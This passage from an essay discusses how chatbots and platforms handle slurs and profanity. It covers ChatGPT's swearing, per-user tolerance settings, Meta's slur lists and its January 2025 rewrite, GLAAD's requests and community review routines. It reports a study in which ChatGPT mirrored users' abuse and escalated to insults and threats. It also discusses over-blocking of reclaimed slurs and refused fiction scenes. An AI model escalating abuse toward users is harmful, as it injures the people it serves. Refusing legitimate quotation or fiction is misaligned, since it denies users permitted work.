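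Barlow suspected that ChatGPT had started swearing because of the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week and which let context override the guideline on swearing. The Model Spec explains why ChatGPT was allowed to swear, but not why it started in August, since the guideline and the pirate example were already in the February 2025 version. OpenAI also didn't list swearing among the main changes in its August 18 update.

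A change of model is a more likely cause. Jordan News, citing Business Insider, reports that the swearing increased at about the time OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users. The only evidence for this link is the timing, and OpenAI declined to comment. The reports are also anecdotal, so they do not show how much more often ChatGPT swore.

Some users thought the chatbot was copying them. One, Alexis Boger, said it had started to mirror her "profanity-laced style". An Australian user found the conversations more natural, while Barlow liked the change but expected other people would not. A chatbot that adapts in this way relies on a guess about each person's tolerance, instead of having users state it as Chien and colleagues' program does.

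Guessing a user's tolerance for profanity is fairly harmless, because a wrong guess usually causes only brief annoyance, but guessing would be much riskier for slurs. Someone who jokes with the t-word in one conversation may not want a model to use it in the next, and someone who quotes abuse they received has not asked for more. The OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) summarises research from Lancaster University in which ChatGPT mirrored abuse after sustained hostility and sometimes went further, with insults and explicit threats. A user's tone is therefore weak evidence of what they want to read.

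In November 2026, Vals, a company that tests language models, found profanity in the working notes that some models produce while attempting a task, which users normally do not see. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports that one model wrote "fuck" 316 times in 50 of its 2,655 runs, 241 of them in just two runs. According to *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (TechSpot, 2026), the swearing mostly occurs when a model is stuck. A product that displays these notes should apply the user's language settings to them too, even though the swearing has little to do with users' preferences.

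### Individual settings and community decisions

Personal settings are most useful where members of a group disagree. The five raters could not agree on the movie-night post, but with a setting each, Adam could see the f-word and Dana could hide it without either having to win a vote. OpenAI's Joanne Jang made a similar point about the company's models in 2025. In an interview quoted in MSPoweruser's *OpenAI promises that its future models won't be as censored*, she said that OpenAI could not create one model with a single set of standards "that everyone in the world will love".

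Letting users set their own tolerance works only when the person who chooses the setting is the only one who reads the text. A user with a high tolerance for slurs can ask for taunts to send to a schoolmate, who never agreed to that setting. Novels, shared accounts and group chats raise the same problem. Developers should therefore treat the setting as permission to show offensive words to that user, and apply rules the user cannot relax to requests for messages to other people.

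A chatbot also cannot check who is choosing the setting. This often does not matter for private reading, since a straight reader who allows Al's line to appear in a novel harms nobody. It matters more for words that outsiders are not supposed to use at all. Many Black people might object if a white user could switch on the n-word and have a chatbot greet him with it as a friend would. Demanding proof of race or sexuality would create a record that could endanger people. It would be safer to tie the setting to a purpose, such as fiction or historical quotation, than to the user's identity.

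Adjusting a filter also takes more work for some users than for others. In the pilot's fixed version, the filter fired an average of 4.8 times in conversations that averaged 24 exchanges, or about once every five exchanges. If the system had asked a question each time, talking about identity would have become tedious. People whose everyday language scores as toxic would answer most of the questions, while other users might never see one. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a system's mistakes during a conversation is a psychological burden.

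They also hope that developers can use people's choices as data to reduce bias in toxicity scores. This could bring back the problem personal settings were meant to solve, because most users of a large chatbot do not belong to the group a given slur targets. A classifier trained on everyone's approvals would mainly learn what outsiders tolerate. A record of which slurs someone has approved could also reveal their sexuality or race, so developers should ask for separate consent before using it.

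A community panel could reduce the work for users by choosing the default settings. Many users will never change them, so the defaults will determine what they see. For "queer", a panel might choose "LGBTQ" as the default name for the group and write a clear description of the alternative. Adam would then have to change one setting once, and Ed would not have to do anything to avoid the word.

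## Who has the final say, and how decisions are kept current

A community panel may choose a sensible default for how a chatbot handles the word "queer", but the company that runs the chatbot can replace it the next day. Even if the company keeps the default, it will go out of date as the word's usage changes. Participants therefore need to know how much power they have and how anyone can reopen a decision.

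### Two tests of influence

Suresh and colleagues grade participation on a four-step scale that runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. An organiser can easily claim one of the higher steps, so it helps to ask what participants could change and who could undo those changes. The table covers both questions and adds a veto, which the scale doesn't list separately. The Oversight Board in the table is a body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up in 2020 to review the company's decisions about posts.

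| Degree | What participants could change | Who could undo it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Nothing directly; they give ratings or opinions | The developer, by ignoring them | Raters who compare a chatbot's answers |
| Inclusion | Particular choices, such as what a rule covers | The organisers, when they edit or apply the result | STELA's focus groups |
| Collaboration | The questions and options themselves | Whoever owns the finished data or model | The raters who led Tattle to split Uli's first question in two |
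| Veto | Whether one decision stands | Nobody, within the limits of the veto | The Oversight Board, for single posts |
| Ownership | Everything, including whether to build the system | Only the community | None for a general-purpose language model |

People can contribute to a decision without having the final say. Tattle's contributors renamed the category "sex-related crimes" to "sexual violence" for their own Hindi prompts, but MLCommons kept the old category in its benchmark. Suresh and colleagues find the same gap when the public writes rules for a model. People take part in the discussion, but they are only consulted about changes to the model.

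### How Meta maintains its slur lists

Meta's staff decide which words count as slurs on its platforms, with advice from outsiders. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in 2022, describes a separate list for each "market", meaning a region or community, because countries that share a language may use different slurs. The lists cover users' posts rather than chatbot output, but a chatbot's developer would also have to add words, define exceptions and retire old entries.

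1. A regional team studies what a word means locally and how often people use it on Meta's platforms.
2. The team collects and assesses at least 50 posts containing the word.
3. Policy staff review this evidence against Meta's rules.
4. Staff write guidance on permitted uses, such as reporting or condemning the slur, using it in another sense, or applying it to oneself.
5. Once a year, operations staff and regional teams check whether each word is still offensive enough to stay on the list.

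Fifty posts may be too few to show how a community has reclaimed a word. Only 1.4% of the Reddit comments that Kurrek and colleagues collected were reclaimed uses. If that share held elsewhere, a random sample of 50 posts would have about an even chance of containing none (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49). A regional team could avoid missing these uses by asking members of the group for examples.

Meta's exceptions for slurs also favour people who explain themselves. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy allows self-referential or empowering uses of a slur only "where the speaker's intention is clear", and reviewers lean towards removing a post when context is missing. Friends who use a reclaimed slur among themselves rarely state their intention, because they already understand each other.

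Meta asks civil society groups to suggest words for its slur list. The Oversight Board had asked the company to add a Polish word for Black people and to consult affected groups during audits. In its 2025 reply, published on its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), Meta agreed to involve partner organisations earlier, letting them review major changes before staff finalise a list. It also mentioned extra audits around elections and crises. It started its usual process to assess the Polish word rather than adding it outright. Outside groups can propose slurs and comment on the list, but Meta's staff can still reject their suggestions.

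### Five posts that Meta restored

Meta's written exceptions do not always protect the people they are meant for. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta had removed:

- In Greece, a drag queen described themselves with a word equivalent to the f-word.
- In Berlin, a Turkish speaker did the same in Turkish.
- In Ecuador, someone greeted a friend with a reclaimed slur for Indigenous and mixed-heritage people.
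- In the United States, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's use of the n-word with a slur for white people.
- In India, a video told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur against Dalits.

Meta restored all five after the Board raised them, and Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) acknowledges that the removals were errors. The Indian case is a useful test for chatbot developers, because a model that masked the surname would remove a Dalit hero's name from an account of his own life.

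Five selected cases cannot show how often Meta makes such mistakes. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people could compare across languages, but Meta has not yet shared them. The Board also wants users to say which exception applies when they appeal, and wants human reviewers to see those appeals first. Meta now lets users add context but is still considering whether to give these appeals priority. The Board can overturn the removal of a post, but it cannot make Meta fix the process that removed it. In May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress, some since 2023.

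### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill, although Meta still banned slurs. According to CNN (2025), Meta also dropped its ban on claiming that a protected group does not or should not exist.

Meta's change log shows smaller edits that affect offensive words. The company deleted a statement that slurs create an atmosphere of exclusion even when used against someone outside the group they target. It also deleted a line on insulting curses that gave the b-word as an example, though the word could still break the rules on slurs or insults. Someone who checked only whether Meta still banned slurs would have missed both edits.

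Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes Meta's two main reasons. Policy chief Joel Kaplan argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. Zuckerberg's point is a good one and also applies to reclaimed slurs. But all five posts that Meta later restored were made after the rewrite, so the new rules did not end such mistakes. The digital rights group EFF noted Meta's promise to make fewer errors and hire more appeals staff, but condemned the company for selectively loosening the rules in ways that particularly allowed more anti-LGBTQ speech.

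How Meta made the change matters as much as its content. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the change hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had examined the effects on human rights. Meta replied in June 2025 that it had assessed the risks beforehand, but gave few details. President Trump said the changes were "probably" a result of his threats against Zuckerberg. His remark does not prove why Meta acted, but it shows that companies also face pressure from people outside community groups.

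The new policy also used the word "transgenderism", which many transgender people reject because it presents their identity as an ideology. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) quotes the Board's view that Meta must frame its rules neutrally for them to be legitimate. The Board asked Meta to remove the word. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* (2026) reports that Meta was still "assessing feasibility" almost a year later, and the word remained in the policy in November 2026.

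Outsiders could at least see what Meta had changed. The company kept its own log, and *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) recorded the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. A company sometimes has good reason to change a rule on its own, such as when a new slur spreads during a riot, but it should still publish its reasons and give the affected people a way to challenge the change.

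### What GLAAD asks of developers

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, published *Build for Everyone*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, in June 2026. It covers much more than slurs, but four of its requests directly concern them.

- *Changing slurs.* Developers should keep fine-tuning their models as new slurs and coded insults appear, because retraining from scratch is expensive. Companies that deploy the models should supply up-to-date information as well.
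- *Over-blocking.* Moderation tools should catch abuse without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression. They should also resist mass reporting, in which hostile users file many complaints to get someone's posts removed.
- *Human oversight.* Trained people should make the final decision where harm is possible.
- *Paid engagement.* Companies should involve outside experts early, give them access to data and pay them for their time.

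GLAAD also cites a 2025 survey by LGBT Tech in which 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about bias in AI moderation and 65% hoped that AI moderation would protect them, so many must have held both views.

GLAAD's recommendations do not settle the hardest choice, which is how much over-blocking to accept in exchange for less under-blocking. Its request for human oversight suits posts better than chatbots, because nobody can review every chatbot answer before a user sees it. People could instead make the final decisions about the rules, the test results and disputed refusals. By the two tests, GLAAD is asking for paid collaboration rather than a veto.

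No major AI developer appears to have published a response, and Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* includes none. Partnership on AI, which has GLAAD as a partner, responded supportively. In an interview in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It* (Hendrix, 2026), GLAAD's Jenni Olson mentioned "a variety of kinds of meetings" with companies but named no company or resulting change.

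Olson also recalled working with Google's parent company, Alphabet, on LGBTQ slurs in 2018. GLAAD's partner then was Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind Perspective. Four years later, Kurrek and colleagues reported that Perspective scored reclaimed slurs as high as derogatory ones. Their finding shows why a developer should measure the results of a consultation, though it doesn't show whether Jigsaw ignored the advice or found it hard to apply.

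### Objections to GLAAD's advice

In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*, Benedict Segrest presents GLAAD's position as one-sided because GLAAD wants companies to censor homophobic speech while protecting gay expression. Segrest also criticises GLAAD's evidence. GLAAD quotes a violent message from the companion chatbot Replika, but the study it cites took the message from an anonymous Reddit post that left out the user's prompt. GLAAD also quotes hostile text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, although the same study found large improvements in later models.

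The criticism of the evidence is largely fair. GLAAD acknowledges that its findings about stereotypes come from older models, and argues that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether the problems persist. That is a good reason to test current models, but it is not evidence that they still behave this way. The evidence that systems over-block reclaimed slurs is stronger, because it also comes from audits and from errors Meta has admitted.

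The charge of one-sidedness is weaker for slurs than for other subjects. A rule can allow friendly uses and forbid contemptuous ones for every group, and Meta restored both the white rapper's post and the drag queen's. But GLAAD also wants chatbots to follow medical consensus on conversion therapy and not treat both sides as equal. Someone who disagrees with GLAAD about conversion therapy could still accept its advice on reclaimed slurs. A developer should consider the requests separately, so that support for one does not count as support for all.

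A broader objection is that an advocacy group cannot speak for everyone it represents. GLAAD drew on research, journalism and its own monitoring, and did not ask a cross-section of LGBTQ people to vote on particular words. If a developer consulted only GLAAD about the movie-night post, it would hear one position instead of the disagreement between Adam and Dana. An advocacy group also does not represent the wider public, whose speech the rules restrict too. In April 2025 most of the Oversight Board voted to leave up two posts that misgendered transgender people, because they considered the posts part of a public debate. According to Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, GLAAD found it ironic that the Board also told Meta, in the same decision, to remove an anti-trans term from its policy.

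Unlike a temporary panel, advocacy groups have staff who can follow a problem for years and notice when a company breaks a promise. A sensible arrangement would let these groups request reviews and help recruit participants, while a varied panel of people from the affected community judged the examples. The public could comment on any rule that limited what everyone may write.

### A layer between the model and its uses

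Suresh and colleagues attribute the limits on participation in a general-purpose model partly to commercial interests. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, is often not legally liable for what its customers do with a model, and may fear public criticism from a community board. A government or university would face some of the same limits, because it would also have to make one model work everywhere.

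Under this proposal, each field would have a "subfloor" of shared data, rules and tests between the underlying model and particular products. A non-profit, a union or a local government could own it. In the healthcare example, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve a shared transcription model, and each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether to use it. The examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence that it works.

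Writers' groups that ran a subfloor for fiction together would have more bargaining power than each would have alone. Suresh and colleagues imagine a journalists' union negotiating with developers over the use of its members' work, and a writers' union could similarly press developers for an exception to a hard rule.

The proposal helps people less when they use a general chatbot directly, because no publisher or clinic sits between them and the developer. The developer could let these users choose a community's rules as a setting. The novelist might select the writers' union's rules for fiction, within any hard limits the developer kept.

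Another difficulty is that the same slur matters in many fields. If newsrooms, schools and clinics each ran a separate project on a caste slur, they would keep asking the same Dalit organisations the same questions. It would be better for a community to keep one record of a word's meanings and for each field to add its own rules. Meta does something similar within one company. Its *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers ban slurs in every context, including those where it allows them in ordinary posts.

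GLAAD places the main responsibility on the makers of the underlying models, because companies that build on those models cannot reliably repair a serious flaw in them. The two views are compatible for slurs. The maker has to ensure that the model can tell Al's joke from abuse and can write both when there is good reason. People closer to each use can then decide when it should write them.

### When participation is only a show

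Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that invite people to take part without giving them any power. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns against "happy talk", which celebrates cultural differences without challenging inequality. A company could pay a gay panel to make its chatbot's slang more convincing, advertise the partnership and keep every decision for itself. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) calls it appropriation when institutions take value from a community's language and separate it from the people who created it, and recommends giving communities control and ownership.

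Communities can have worthwhile influence without ownership. The Oversight Board has no power over Meta's procedures, yet Meta agreed to its request for earlier consultation on slur lists. Many of Tattle's contributors preferred to leave decisions about platforms to Tattle. Suresh and colleagues point out that voters in a democracy have no guarantee of getting the result they want. Handing control to a different institution can also move the inequality instead of removing it. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues make this point about national AI projects, which may reduce the dominance of English but still favour some local languages over others. A community board could likewise favour its most prominent members.

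These replies justify limited participation, but they do not excuse a company that exaggerates how much communities participate. In Partnership on AI's *Building AI Systems That Work For Everyone*, Leanna Garfield of GLAAD says she considers engagement performative if organisations report a problem and the company doesn't change its product plans.

Garfield's test needs one qualification, because a company may have a good reason to reject advice. Meta, for example, refused the Board's request to tighten a rule about attacks on "some" members of a group, and explained that the change would probably restrict legitimate speech. Participants who disagree can respond to a stated reason. A developer should therefore publish each recommendation with its outcome and the reason for that outcome. It should also say in advance what participants can change, so that people who find the terms too weak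 can decline to take part.

### A routine for reviewing the rules

Developers could combine Meta's yearly audits with stronger rights for the people who helped write the rules. A yearly audit alone would be too slow to catch a new slur, so other events should also trigger a review.

| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| A year has passed | Every word, exception and test prompt |
| An election or outbreak of violence is near | New slurs and coded insults |
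| The developer changes the model or a filter | Results on the same test prompts as before |
| More appeals succeed | The exception that reviewers keep misapplying |
| A community group presents new examples | The meaning and status of that word |
| A company wants to use the rules for another product | Whether the contributors accept the new purpose |

Suppose reviewers upheld 4 of 40 appeals about one word last quarter and 12 of 40 this quarter. The rise from 10% to 30% is a good reason to look again at the decision on that word, although these figures do not measure the error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of users. The number of complaints alone should not decide anything, because hostile users can organise hundreds of them.

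The developer should call back the people who wrote the rule, including those who lost the vote, and pay them again. It should also replace some panel members at each yearly review, since a panel whose members never change may stop noticing how younger people or newcomers speak. For a regional slur, the panel needs people from that region.

The record of a change should let a stranger understand it. In the earlier discussion of "queer", the five raters left open whether a chatbot could describe Adam and Ed together as part of "the queer poetry scene". If complaints later forced them to decide, the entry might look like this:

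| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Old rule | Use "queer" for someone who uses it for themselves |
| Addition | For a group of named people, use "LGBTQ" unless they all use "queer" |
| Reason | Users objected when the chatbot applied the word to friends who reject it |
| Vote | Four to one; Adam considers "queer" a general term |
| Test results | 9 of 20 answers followed the new rule before the change, and 18 of 20 after it |
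| Side effects | None found in titles, quotations or names of degrees |
| Start and next review | The model version and both dates |
| Who can reverse it | The panel; in an emergency the company, for 30 days, with published reasons |

The time limit in the last row lets the company act quickly but prevents an emergency change from becoming permanent without the panel's agreement. An outside archive should keep a copy of the record in case the company edits or deletes its own.

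Users need a way to appeal a single answer. A refusal could include a button that lets the user choose a reason for the appeal, such as fiction, quotation or reclaimed use, without proving their identity. Someone who knows the language and the community should reply by a fixed date. Affected people also need a way to challenge the rule itself, and some of the people reviewing that challenge should be new to the case. If a novelist wins an appeal over a refused scene, the developer should ask permission to add the request to the test prompts, to check whether the next version of the model refuses it again.
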